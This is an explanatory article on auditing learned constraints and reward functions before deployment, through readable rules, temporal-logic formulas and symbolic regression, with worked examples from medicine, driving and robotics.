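# Auditing Learned Constraints and Reward Models by Reading Them Before Deployment

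## What is learned, and what an auditor is asked to approve

A constraint is a condition that behaviour must not violate, whatever reward a violation would bring. A reward function scores states, actions or outcomes by how desirable they are. Engineers often cannot write either one down in full, so they have a program infer constraints from recordings of skilled people at work, and reward functions from people's choices between alternatives. The result is usually a neural network, which nobody can check by looking at its weights. Auditing it means expressing what the program learned as a readable rule in logic, algebra, code or plain words, and having a person (the auditor) judge whether the rule is right before any system acts on it.

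The best-known example of reading a learned model before deployment is a medical case from the 1990s. A large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A less accurate, rule-based program learned the rule that if a patient has a history of asthma, the risk of death is lower.

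The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner, as Caruana (2017) later pointed out. But the records showed how patients fared after treatment, and the project's aim was to estimate a patient's risk before anyone had decided on treatment. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made the rule true. Testing the rule on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, since those patients had received the same care. A doctor could spot it at a glance, because the rule was one line long, concerned a familiar disease and treated asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia when it should raise it.

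The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but in a single weight that somebody could set to zero or make positive. The networks could also have been repaired, but the researchers worried about what else they had learned that nobody could see. That worry proved justified two decades later, when Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model, a sum of separate curves for single features and a few pairs of features, to 14,199 of the old cases. It predicted slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with. It showed the asthma effect again and two others like it. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. According to a talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible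 Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain, although the researchers believe that the neural network had learned the pattern.

### Rewards, costs and thresholds

The pneumonia models only made predictions, but constraints and reward functions steer systems that act, usually over many steps. The standard description of such a system is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches, mostly by trial and error, for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

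A constraint enters this picture as a cost function, which scores how far a state or action violates it, together with a threshold. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The steps run from $t=0$ to $T$, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The reward function is $r$, the cost function is $c$, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average cost within $\epsilon$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu,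 Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that allows several constraints, each with its own cost function and threshold, and adds a term that favours varied behaviour.

The threshold deserves as much attention as the cost function, because the cost function alone doesn't show whether a constraint is soft or hard. Suppose a collision has cost 1, everything else has cost 0, and discounting is negligible. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the policy may crash in one run out of a hundred and still satisfy the constraint, so the constraint is soft. With $\epsilon=0$, no run may crash, because costs are never negative, and the constraint is hard.

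It also matters whether the program learned a constraint or a penalty, even where the two lead to the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues give a small example, and the numbers here are chosen to fit it. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain place. The second-shortest earns 9 and avoids that place, and experts always take it. A ban on the place would explain their choice, but so would a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. In a new setting where the second path earns only 8, an agent that learned the ban would still take that path, while an agent that learned the penalty would go through the place because 8.5 is more than 8.

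### Inferring a constraint from a detour

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most tasks involve doing one thing while avoiding certain others, and the thing to do is often easy to state. Their method therefore takes the reward function as given and infers the constraint from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of an expert who does the task and obeys the constraint. In their example, the expert takes the upper of two bridges even though the lower one is quicker. Anyone who knows the reward can infer that the lower bridge is off limits, even without knowing that there is a lion on it.

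A grid makes the reasoning exact. Start and goal lie in the same row, four moves apart. Moves go up, down, left or right, and each costs one point. The straight route earns −4. The expert steps up and around the middle square, takes six moves and earns −6. Why give up two points? Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of an expert who prefers high-reward routes without always choosing the very best:

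$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\,r(\tau)}\;\mathbb{1}[\tau\ \text{allowed}]}{Z}.$$

In this formula $\tau$ is a route and $r(\tau)$ its total reward. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the route breaks no constraint and 0 if it does, and $Z$ adds up $e^{r(\tau)}$ over all allowed routes, so that the probabilities sum to one. If every square were open, the straight route should turn up $e^{2}$ times as often as the expert's detour, or about seven times. A stack of recordings that contains only the detour would be very surprising. Put the middle square off limits, and the straight route drops out of $Z$, which makes each remaining route more probable and the recordings less surprising. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no constraints and keeps adding whichever one raises the probability of the demonstrations most. (A detour below the middle square would have been just as short. The expert never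 took it, and the recordings alone do not settle whether that side is off limits too.)

Larger problems have too many states to try one by one, so programs train a policy under the current estimate of the constraint, then raise the penalty for what that policy does and the expert does not. They repeat these two steps until the policy behaves like the expert. Anwar and colleagues use a neural network to classify each combination of state and action as allowed or not. They want a hard constraint, but the network's output never quite reaches 0 or 1, so they set the threshold to a very small positive number.

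Letting a half-trained policy try things out is risky when the constraint concerns safety. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning a model of the robot's motion from the safe demonstrations alone. They use that model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and they count it as evidence of what is forbidden without running it. The principle is the same as in the grid example, and the learned constraint is again a neural network.

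All of this depends on the assumed reward. If the expert in the grid walked around the middle square to avoid a puddle, and the reward function leaves puddles out, the program will turn a mild dislike into a prohibition. Even with the right reward, the learned region may differ from what an auditor expects. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an idealised version of the method recovers the states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure. For a car in a forest, those states include being close to a tree at high speed, as well as hitting it.

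### Scores from pairwise choices

Reward models for language models come from a different kind of evidence. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network learns to give each answer a score that accounts for the picks. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

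$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_1)}+e^{\,r(x,y_2)}}.$$

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a typical recipe. It takes a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and trains the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

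Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so pairwise choices can reveal only differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point from the statistical side. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities the same, so an auditor can't interpret a score of 4 by itself. The scale also has no threshold below which an answer is unacceptable, whereas a constraint comes with one.

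### Why read the function at all

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give two reasons to read a learned objective rather than rely on watching what the trained system does. One is that an objective may be simpler than the behaviour it produces. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky: a passenger in a strange city cannot predict any of the driver's turns on the way to the airport, but can predict that the car will arrive there. They expect this gap to widen as agents become more capable. This is a conjecture about the objective, not the network that stores it, and a reward model with 72 billion parameters is no easier to interpret than a policy of the same size.

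The other reason seems to me-free of such doubts: bad behaviour has more than one possible cause.

If a trained agent fails at its task, the reward function may be wrong, or training may have failed to find a good policy for a correct one. Watching the agent does not show which happened. Good behaviour can also mislead. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show that a learned reward can look sound when researchers judge it by the policy that trained alongside it, and then fail to train a new policy from scratch.

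Quite different reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so an oddity that an auditor finds by reading a reward function may do no harm in practice. Michaud and colleagues concede that their inspection methods raise false alarms of this kind.

### Three questions for every audit

An auditor almost never reads the network itself. Someone produces a readable version, and the auditor reads that. The first question is therefore whether the text matches what the system runs. Fidelity measures this: it is how closely the readable version reproduces the outputs of the learned function, on a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no outputs, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it as the share of inputs on which the two agree. For numerical outputs, one common measure is

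$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

where $f$ is the learned function, $g$ the readable version and $x$ an input. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

That formula does not include real-world outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%. Fidelity also depends on the choice of test inputs. If the learned constraint allows 99% of the states in a test set, a "rule" that permits everything agrees with it 99% of the time.

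A reader may still misunderstand the text. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found that people judged logical rules for a simple game correctly only 45% of the time.

The rule may still not be what people want. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system obeys a given rule, from validation, which checks that the rule is the right one. NASA's systems engineering handbook warns that systems sometimes pass verification and fail validation. For example, a computer could prove that a triage program follows the asthma rule for every possible patient, and the program would still send people with asthma home.

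A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Doctors understood the asthma rule and knew it was wrong. But the rule came from the rule learner, and nobody had measured how well the rule learner's output matched the neural networks. If the project had repaired the networks for asthma and approved them on that basis, it would probably have put them into clinical use with the chest-pain error still in them.

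## Learning constraints as logical rules

In the pneumonia project, one program produced the readable rules, but a different model would have assessed the patients. Some methods avoid this mismatch by learning the constraint as a readable rule, so the agent can run the same text that the auditor reads. This mostly ensures that the text matches the constraint the agent uses, but the auditor still has the harder task of judging whether the rule is right.

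Scobee and Sastry's algorithm already returned a simple, readable list of forbidden states and actions. Anyone can check a single entry, but Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, points out that a long list gives the reader no general view and that its entries apply to only one map. People who learn to drive use the concept "road" instead of memorising every position that is off the road, so one rule is enough, and it still works in another town.

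### A rule for a blocked shortcut

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, test their method on a small navigation task. An agent crosses a flat area from the bottom left to the top right in as few steps as possible. Part of the area is off limits, as a newly laid lane might be. The method gets from recordings to a rule in four steps:

1. It trains an autoencoder on the positions that experts visited. This is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar positions well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error marks a place where experts are unlikely to go.
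2. It trains an agent in a simulator that lacks the constraint. This agent takes the shortcut.
3. It computes the reconstruction error for every position in both sets of runs. If the shortcut agent goes somewhere and the error there is large, the place is useful for reaching the goal and experts still avoid it. The method counts it as probably forbidden.
4. It fits a second network to these labels. The first layer holds ten tests, each of which checks on which side of a line a position lies. The next layer joins tests with "and" into as many as 25 clauses, and the last joins the clauses with "or".

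After training, the second network reads off as a formula of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Here a single clause remained, and it defines the forbidden ground:

$$x<10.9\ \text{ and }\ y>7.6 .$$

Baert and colleagues compare this region with the true one using intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. The score ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions, and the learned rule scored 0.86.

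Real demonstrators sometimes break the rules, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 10, 20 and 30% of the expert runs coming from agents that ignored the constraint and took the shortcut. The last two columns below show the result of applying each learned rule to two example points.

| Runs that break the constraint | Learned rule for forbidden ground | Overlap with the true region | Point (5, 5) | Point (5, 10) |
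|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 | allowed | forbidden |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 | allowed | forbidden |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 | allowed | allowed |

All four rules have the same form and are equally easy to read. The wording doesn't show that the last one is worse than the first, so only an auditor who knows the setting where the rules apply would notice.

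The overlap score also doesn't show whether a rule forbids too much or too little. With up to 20% violators, the forbidden region grows, and the agent can't use some areas that are safe. At 30%, the region shrinks to a strip at the top, and the rule allows most of what the clean rule had forbidden. The second error is much worse for safety, but the score penalises both in the same way. Baert and colleagues conclude that the method copes with up to 20% of violators. That seems generous, since at that level a third of the two regions' combined area lies in only one of them. They call the results preliminary, and the evidence is one toy task with one rule per noise level.

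The formula can also differ slightly from the trained network. The rule network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the formula matches that output only once training has pushed the network's weights close to binary values. Whoever deploys the constraint should run the formula rather than the network. Baert and colleagues left for later work the question of how to give the rule to an agent.

### Rules with concepts in them

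Constraints written as coordinates are hard to understand without a map. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses familiar concepts such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. It applies inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that permits every good example and excludes every bad one.

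Bad examples are scarce because few people record dangerous driving on purpose, so the method generates its own using Scobee and Sastry's reasoning. In each round, it looks at the actions no expert took, picks the one that an agent unaware of the missing constraint would be most likely to take, and adds it to a list of forbidden actions. A program called ILASP then looks for rules that permit everything the experts did and exclude everything on the list. Anything else those rules exclude also becomes forbidden before the next round.

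The Tower of Hanoi shows how far one bad example can reach. The player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. An agent that doesn't know this soon does it, and ILASP generalises from there. The whole learned program, which Baert reprints, is one line:

`:- V1 < V2; on(V1,V2).`

The sign at the start means "it must never be the case that", and the semicolon means "and". The discs are numbered from largest to smallest, so `V1 < V2` means that disc V1 is the larger one. The line is exact and correct, but readers need to know the numbering to interpret it. A reader who assumes that V1 is the smaller disc will conclude that the program has the game backwards.

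The traffic rules come from SUMO, a traffic simulator. For a crossroads where cars from the right go first, the method learned seven rules. One is `:- carOnTheRight; not go(zero).`, which forbids anything except standing still while there is a car on the right. Another is `:- go(west).`, which forbids driving west. That is correct at this junction, where every road is one-way, but nothing in the rule restricts it to this junction, and it would be wrong almost anywhere else. For a crossroads with traffic lights, the method learned thirteen rules. Nine keep the car on the road, and four stop it at a red light.

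At the crossroads with lights, learned rules prevented more violations than a plain list of forbidden actions. The researchers trained 400 agents in each of three conditions. Agents without constraints had a 32% chance of breaking a traffic rule during training and a 3.6% chance afterwards. With a list of forbidden actions inferred in the same number of rounds, the chances were 25% and 1.1%. With the learned rules, both were zero. The method removes forbidden actions from an agent's options, so an agent can break a traffic rule only if the learned rules fail to cover it. The absence of violations therefore means that the learned rules covered every traffic rule the agents would otherwise have broken.

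With too few recordings, the method can learn a wrong rule. If the light happened to be green whenever an expert arrived, the recordings contain no stops at red, and the program may infer that a car must never be in front of a red light. A driver would reject this rule immediately, because no car can make the light stay green, but couldn't judge a rule like "x < 10 and y > 13.8". Familiar concepts therefore help the auditor, but in this method people have to write the definitions of "road" and "junction" and set the limits of the search by hand.

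That work helps when the map changes. At a new site that combined both kinds of junction, people only had to redefine where the roads and junctions were. Agents with both sets of rules never broke them during or after training, while agents without rules had a 22% chance of a violation during training.

### Fifteen clauses from motorway traffic

The method used for the crossroads has to go through every state and action to find the next forbidden one before ILASP can look for rules, so it is impractical in most realistic settings. For larger settings, Baert drops the concepts and uses a one-class decision tree. The tree encloses the recorded behaviour in boxes, each with lower and upper limits on some of the features, and treats everything outside the boxes as forbidden.

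This forbids far too much, since experts also avoid places where they have no reason to go. A second step therefore trains an agent under all the clauses and keeps only those it repeatedly violates while pursuing reward. A clause the agent almost never violates probably describes a place it has no reason to visit.

Baert applied this to highD, a collection of car movements recorded on German motorways. Fifteen clauses remained. Most of the short ones look sensible, such as minimum distances to the road edges and to the cars in front and behind. One forbids a forward speed below 20.67, so a car that stops for a traffic jam violates it. The last clause combines five measurements to forbid staying in the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is clear far ahead and behind, which pushes the car left for no good reason. Baert calls it "debatable" whether anyone wants this.

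Agents trained with this formula left the road less often and had fewer collisions than agents trained without constraints or with a hand-tuned reward. Collision statistics alone would have supported approving the formula, but a reviewer would find its two odd clauses only by reading it to the end.

### Rules about order

All the rules so far can be checked one moment at a time. But "Keep out of the blue area until you have been to the green one" allows or forbids the same position depending on what happened before. Temporal logic handles such rules by adding operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The usual operators have the following meanings when checked on a recorded run from a given step onwards.

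| Operator | Symbols | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| next p | X, ○ | p holds at the next step |
| always p | G, □ | p holds now and at every later step |
| eventually p | F, ◇ | p holds now or at some later step |
| p until q | U | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |
| p release q | R | q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds; if p never holds, q holds to the end |

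The words are close to everyday English without matching it. A person can wait for a bus until it comes and never see one, whereas "p until q" fails if q never happens. Baert defines a further operator, "then", for tasks such as collecting wood before going to a workbench:

$$a\ \text{then}\ b\;=\;\mathrm{F}\,(a\wedge \mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{F}\,b),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". His gloss is that $a$ should become true before $b$ does. The formula asks for less. An agent that goes to the workbench, leaves to fetch wood and comes back also satisfies it, because there is a visit to the bench after the wood. Slips like this may be part of the reason why the people whom Siu and colleagues tested judged temporal rules so badly.

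Baert's own learner for such formulas can work without named concepts, but the reader then needs the coordinates of each place to know what the letters in a formula refer to. In one result, the true task was "a, then c", and the program returned "b, then a". The two formulas agree, because the program assigns letters to places in the order it discovers them, and its b was the task designer's a, while its a was the designer's c.

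### A search that plays against an agent

That learner builds its formulas from three fixed patterns. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) drop this restriction in *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning) and let a program assemble formulas freely. ILCL sets up a game between a genetic search that proposes constraints and an agent that trains to obey them while maximizing its reward.

The search starts with short formulas, each of which applies an operator to simple comparisons such as "distance to red > θ". It tunes the thresholds and keeps the best formulas. To produce the next generation, it swaps parts between them and replaces, removes or inserts pieces. The score of a formula $\phi$ is

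$$\frac{\text{agents' runs that break }\phi}{\text{all agents' runs}}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every demonstration obeys }\phi,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score penalises length to favour simple formulas. The highest-scoring formula forbids as much as possible of what agents have done so far and nothing that experts did. The method then trains a new agent under that formula and adds its runs to the pool for the next round. Adding these runs matters because almost any formula can distinguish an expert from a beginner. As the agents improve, only a formula that captures what they still do wrong can score well. Finally, the method returns the formula whose agent acts most like the experts.

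Cho and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks, using 20 demonstrations for each of the two navigation tasks and 100 for each of the other two. In the first navigation task, the agent had to avoid red areas throughout and blue areas until it reached green. In the second, it had to visit red, green and blue in that order. The third task was to wipe a surface while pressing hard enough between two points. The fourth was to insert a thin peg into a shallow hole without losing contact.

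The evaluation compared ILCL with five baselines. Three learn numerical constraints on single states and actions, and two imitate the expert by splitting the task into stages. ILCL broke the true constraint least often in every training environment, although its worst rate there was still 32.5%. In new environments, with larger maps, wavy surfaces and steeply tilted holes, the baselines broke the constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, with one exception in the wiping task. The three numerical baselines were unlikely to do well, because a constraint on single moments cannot express the order of events. Their failure shows that these tasks need temporal rules, but it is weaker evidence that ILCL's search method is good.

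The learned formulas are more informative than the rates. For the first navigation task, the true constraint and the learned one were

$$\text{true:}\quad \Box\,(d_R>0.2)\ \wedge\ \big(d_B>0.25\ \;\mathcal U\;\ d_G<0.08\big)$$

$$\text{learned:}\quad \big(\Box\,(d_R>0.205)\ \wedge\ d_B>0.267\big)\ \;\mathcal U\;\ d_G<0.081$$

where $d_R$, $d_B$ and $d_G$ are the distances to the nearest red, blue and green areas. The true one means: always stay more than 0.2 away from red, and stay more than 0.25 away from blue until you are within 0.08 of green. A quick reading of the learned one is "avoid red and blue until you reach green", which would make red safe to enter afterwards. That reading is wrong. The "always" inside the bracket applies from the first step to the end of the run, so the ban on red continues after green.

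The learned formula is too permissive in two cases. If a run starts at green, the "until" is satisfied at once and the ban on red no longer applies. An agent that stops 0.0805 from green also counts as having arrived under the learned formula but not under the true one. Both gaps are narrow. Among 1,000 runs that obeyed the learned formula, 1.3% broke the true constraint.

The formula for the second navigation task was much worse, although it looks about as tidy:

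$$\big(\Diamond\,(d_B<0.041)\ \;\mathcal U\;\ d_G<0.049\big)\ \;\mathcal U\;\ d_R<0.061 .$$

The rule lists the colours in the reverse of the order the agent should visit them, and a run that starts at red satisfies it without visiting green or blue. Of the runs that satisfied the rule, 18.5% broke the true constraint.

Those percentages measure the formula, not whether an agent obeys it. In the peg task, 11.2% of runs that obeyed the example formula printed by Cho and colleagues still broke the true constraint, but the agents trained for new hole angles broke it in 63.3% of runs. The researchers note that a violation lasting a single step counts as a failure, and that the violations were mostly slight. They also blame their training method, which turns the constraint into a penalty that the agent weighs against reward. An auditor could therefore read and approve the constraint used in training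 and still get an agent that often violates it. The traffic agents could not violate theirs, because the forbidden actions were no longer available to them.

### What the methods need and what their rules cannot express

| Method | Simulator | What people supply | Demonstrators who break the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule network | needed, without the constraint | numerical features | overlap falls from 0.86 to 0.67 at 20% |
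| Constraint inference with inductive logic programming | needed, small enough for the inference step to go through every state | concepts, background rules, limits of the search | the method assumes there are none |
| One-class tree | needed only to thin out the clauses | numerical features | Baert expects it to tolerate a few |
| ILCL | needed, with the reward | numerical features that bear on the constraint | one is enough to give the true formula a score of zero |

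The last entry follows from the scoring formula. If a single expert run violates the true constraint, the search must discard that constraint and return a different one, which will be just as well formed.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) address part of this problem in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, which considers recordings garbled by faulty sensors. Their method groups each recording with every version that differs from it in at most k places, and the formula has to fit only one version in each group. For example, a two-step recording with a in the first step and b in the second has five versions when k = 1. They report that the formulas come closer to the true ones than those of earlier methods. However, the user has to know how many errors to allow for, and the method needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good.

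*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) takes bad examples from aviation incident reports and good ones from routine movements at airports. Language models turn the reports into logical facts, with many mistakes, and inductive logic programming filters out facts that don't fit together. The resulting rules flag dangerous situations with an F1 score 23.6% higher than that of a purely neural approach, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of dangers that raise an alarm. The filter also drops any rule that explains less than a fifth as many incidents as the best-supported rule. This removes flukes, but it can also remove rules about rare kinds of accident, since they explain few incidents too, and an auditor who reads the final list will not see that they are missing.

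Several formulas often fit the same recordings. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, a 2026 paper, belongs to a line of work on using questions to tell such formulas apart.

Most of these languages also treat every rule as absolute, while people's norms usually have exceptions, such as letting drivers pull onto the verge for an ambulance. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) gives each logical rule a weight that depends on when the program learned it, so that later rules can override earlier ones. An auditor therefore needs to know the order in which the rules were learned as well as their text. The weights also enter the agent's reward as penalties, so the agent may break a rule and accept the penalty, which it could not do if the rule were a ban.

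Learned rules can only use concepts in their vocabulary, however much data is available. Wang and colleagues have experts fix the list of permitted concepts in advance, so a cause of accidents that is not on the list cannot appear in any rule. The way a method tests numerical features also limits its rules. For example, a safe following distance grows with speed. The rule network can express this because its tests are lines that can combine two features. The one-class tree and ILCL compare one feature at a time with a fixed number. Unless someone supplies the time gap between cars as a feature, they can only approximate the rule with separate distance limits for different speed ranges, or use one distance that is too short at high speed and needlessly long at low speed.

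## Fitting a formula, a tree or a program to a learned function

An algebraic formula can, with a single multiplication, make the safe following distance grow with speed. Formulas, decision trees and short programs can also return a number instead of a yes or no, so they suit cost and reward functions as well as bans.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and finds the numbers that make it fit. Symbolic regression searches for the form too. The engineer supplies input variables, constants and operators such as +, × and the square root, and a program combines them in search of a short expression that fits the data or reproduces the outputs of another function.

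Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes a free program for this called PySR. It stores each candidate as a tree. In 0.5 × d, the multiplication sign is the root, and 0.5 and d hang from it. With its default settings, the search works as follows:

1. It creates 40 separate populations, each with 1,000 small random expressions.
2. It draws 12 expressions from a population and usually picks the fittest of them.
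3. It copies the winner and makes a random change, called a mutation. This might be a new constant, a different operator, an extra node or a deleted branch. Now and then it takes two winners and swaps branches between them instead.
4. The new expression replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst one would make the population settle on a single form too early.
5. After many such changes, the program simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants. It then copies some good expressions into other populations.

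An expression's fitness depends on its loss, which is usually its average squared error, and on its length. The simplest way to combine them is

$$\text{loss}(E)=\text{error}(E)+\lambda\,C(E),$$

where $C(E)$ is the number of nodes in expression $E$, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error one node fewer is worth. The tree for 0.5 × d has three nodes. PySR itself uses a penalty that rises for whichever lengths have become common, so that it keeps trying both short and long expressions. *SRCO* (2026) sets a fixed maximum length instead.

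Length is only a rough guide to readability. Cranmer points out that the dilogarithm function may be familiar to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids. PySR lets users define complexity themselves.

The search returns the best formula it found at each length. The useful ones form the Pareto frontier, a curve of error against complexity. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains that a formula belongs on this frontier if no other formula is both simpler and more accurate. A person or a default setting then chooses one formula from the curve. An auditor should also see the neighbouring formulas, because one only a few nodes longer may contain a condition that the chosen formula lacks.

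Language models can also search for formulas. In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained one to write formulas directly from tables of numbers and then improve them over a few rounds of feedback. During training, a formula received no reward if it was malformed or its units were inconsistent. On a benchmark of physics equations, the method recovered the exact form, ignoring the values of constants, in 57.98% of cases. Physics is a favourable setting because a short true formula is known to exist, which may not be so for a reward network.

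### Describing the network or replacing it

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, distinguish models that are readable by design from explanations fitted afterwards to models that aren't. Symbolic regression can produce either, depending on whether the agent runs the formula or keeps using a trained network that the formula only describes. A description may not be faithful to the network, and it has been proved that even a perfectly faithful one can mislead.

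*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) records the inputs and outputs of one part of a trained network, uses PySR to fit formulas to them, and lets the user replace that part with a chosen formula. The resulting system runs the formula itself, but it is a different system from the one that was trained.

In one of their experiments, they trained a network on a single run of the Lorenz system, a set of equations with chaotic behaviour, and replaced its core with formulas. The original network predicted that run best, but the version with formulas made much smaller errors over 200 new runs, probably because the network had learned quirks of its training run that the formulas left out. This helps an engineer who deploys the formulas, but an auditor who read them in order to approve the original network would have missed those quirks.

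A learned function may also not follow any single formula. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues in which networks predicted planetary orbits accurately but had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. Symbolic regression on the networks' predictions gave different force laws for different samples. Anyone who fitted a formula to only one sample could have mistaken it for what the network had learned in general.

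### A speed limit that fits the data

Suppose a robot has to slow down near people. The true limit, in metres per second, is 0.5d, where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. In other words, the robot must always stay at least two seconds away. The recordings cover distances from 1 to 3 metres, and the search returns

$$v_{\max}=0.125\,d^2+0.375 .$$

On perfect data, PySR would discard this formula because 0.5d is shorter and exact. But people rarely demonstrate a limit exactly. If the demonstrators happened to drive a little slower than necessary at around two metres, the longer formula would fit their speeds better.

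Subtracting the true limit from the learned one gives 0.125(d − 1)(d − 3), which is zero at 1 and 3 metres, negative between them and positive everywhere else. Within the range of the data, the formula is therefore never too permissive, and it is too strict by at most 0.125 m/s. On both sides of that range, it always sets the speed limit too high.

| Distance (m) | True limit (m/s) | Learned limit (m/s) | Difference (m/s) |
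|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | +0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.875 | +1.875 |

Checking the units gives the first hint. For 0.5d to be a speed, the 0.5 has to be "per second", which restates the two-second rule. In the learned formula, the 0.125 has to be "per metre per second", which doesn't correspond to any obvious safety rule. The 0.375 has to be the speed that the robot may still have when it touches someone. This doesn't prove the formula wrong, because almost any formula is consistent if its constants can be given suitable units. A stricter check that treats constants as pure numbers would reject the correct formula too, because half a distance is a distance, not a speed. Checking the units is useful mainly because it makes the auditor ask what each constant means.

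The limiting cases are more decisive. At zero distance the robot should stop, but the formula allows it to move at 0.375 m/s. At large distances, the allowed speed grows with the square of the distance, so the robot would reach a person who is further away in less time. At six metres, it would take 1.2 seconds. An auditor can find both problems by hand, without any data.

A third check is to calculate values outside the range of the data. This requires knowing that range, which the formula doesn't show, so whoever hands over the formula should state the range next to it. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar, 2025) similarly criticizes an earlier formula for friction in a robot arm. That formula came from slow movements of one joint at a time and isn't guaranteed to make sense for fast movements.

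If the formula describes a trained network, the auditor can also query the network at distances that the recordings don't cover. Suppose the network has learned 0.5d perfectly. The formula's fidelity is then 0.90 on distances spread evenly from 1 to 3 metres, but 0.41 on distances from 0 to 6 metres. The wider test shows that the formula and the network differ, but not which is right, because the network learned from the same recordings and is also extrapolating at six metres.

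An engineer who spots the problem at zero distance can easily repair it. PySR accepts a weight for each data point, so the engineer can add "distance 0, speed 0" with a large weight and search again. Comparing several formulas also helps. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample many formulas according to how probable each is given the data. If such a sample contained both speed limits, their disagreement at six metres would show that the recordings don't determine the speed limit there.

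### Learned inequalities and evolved rewards

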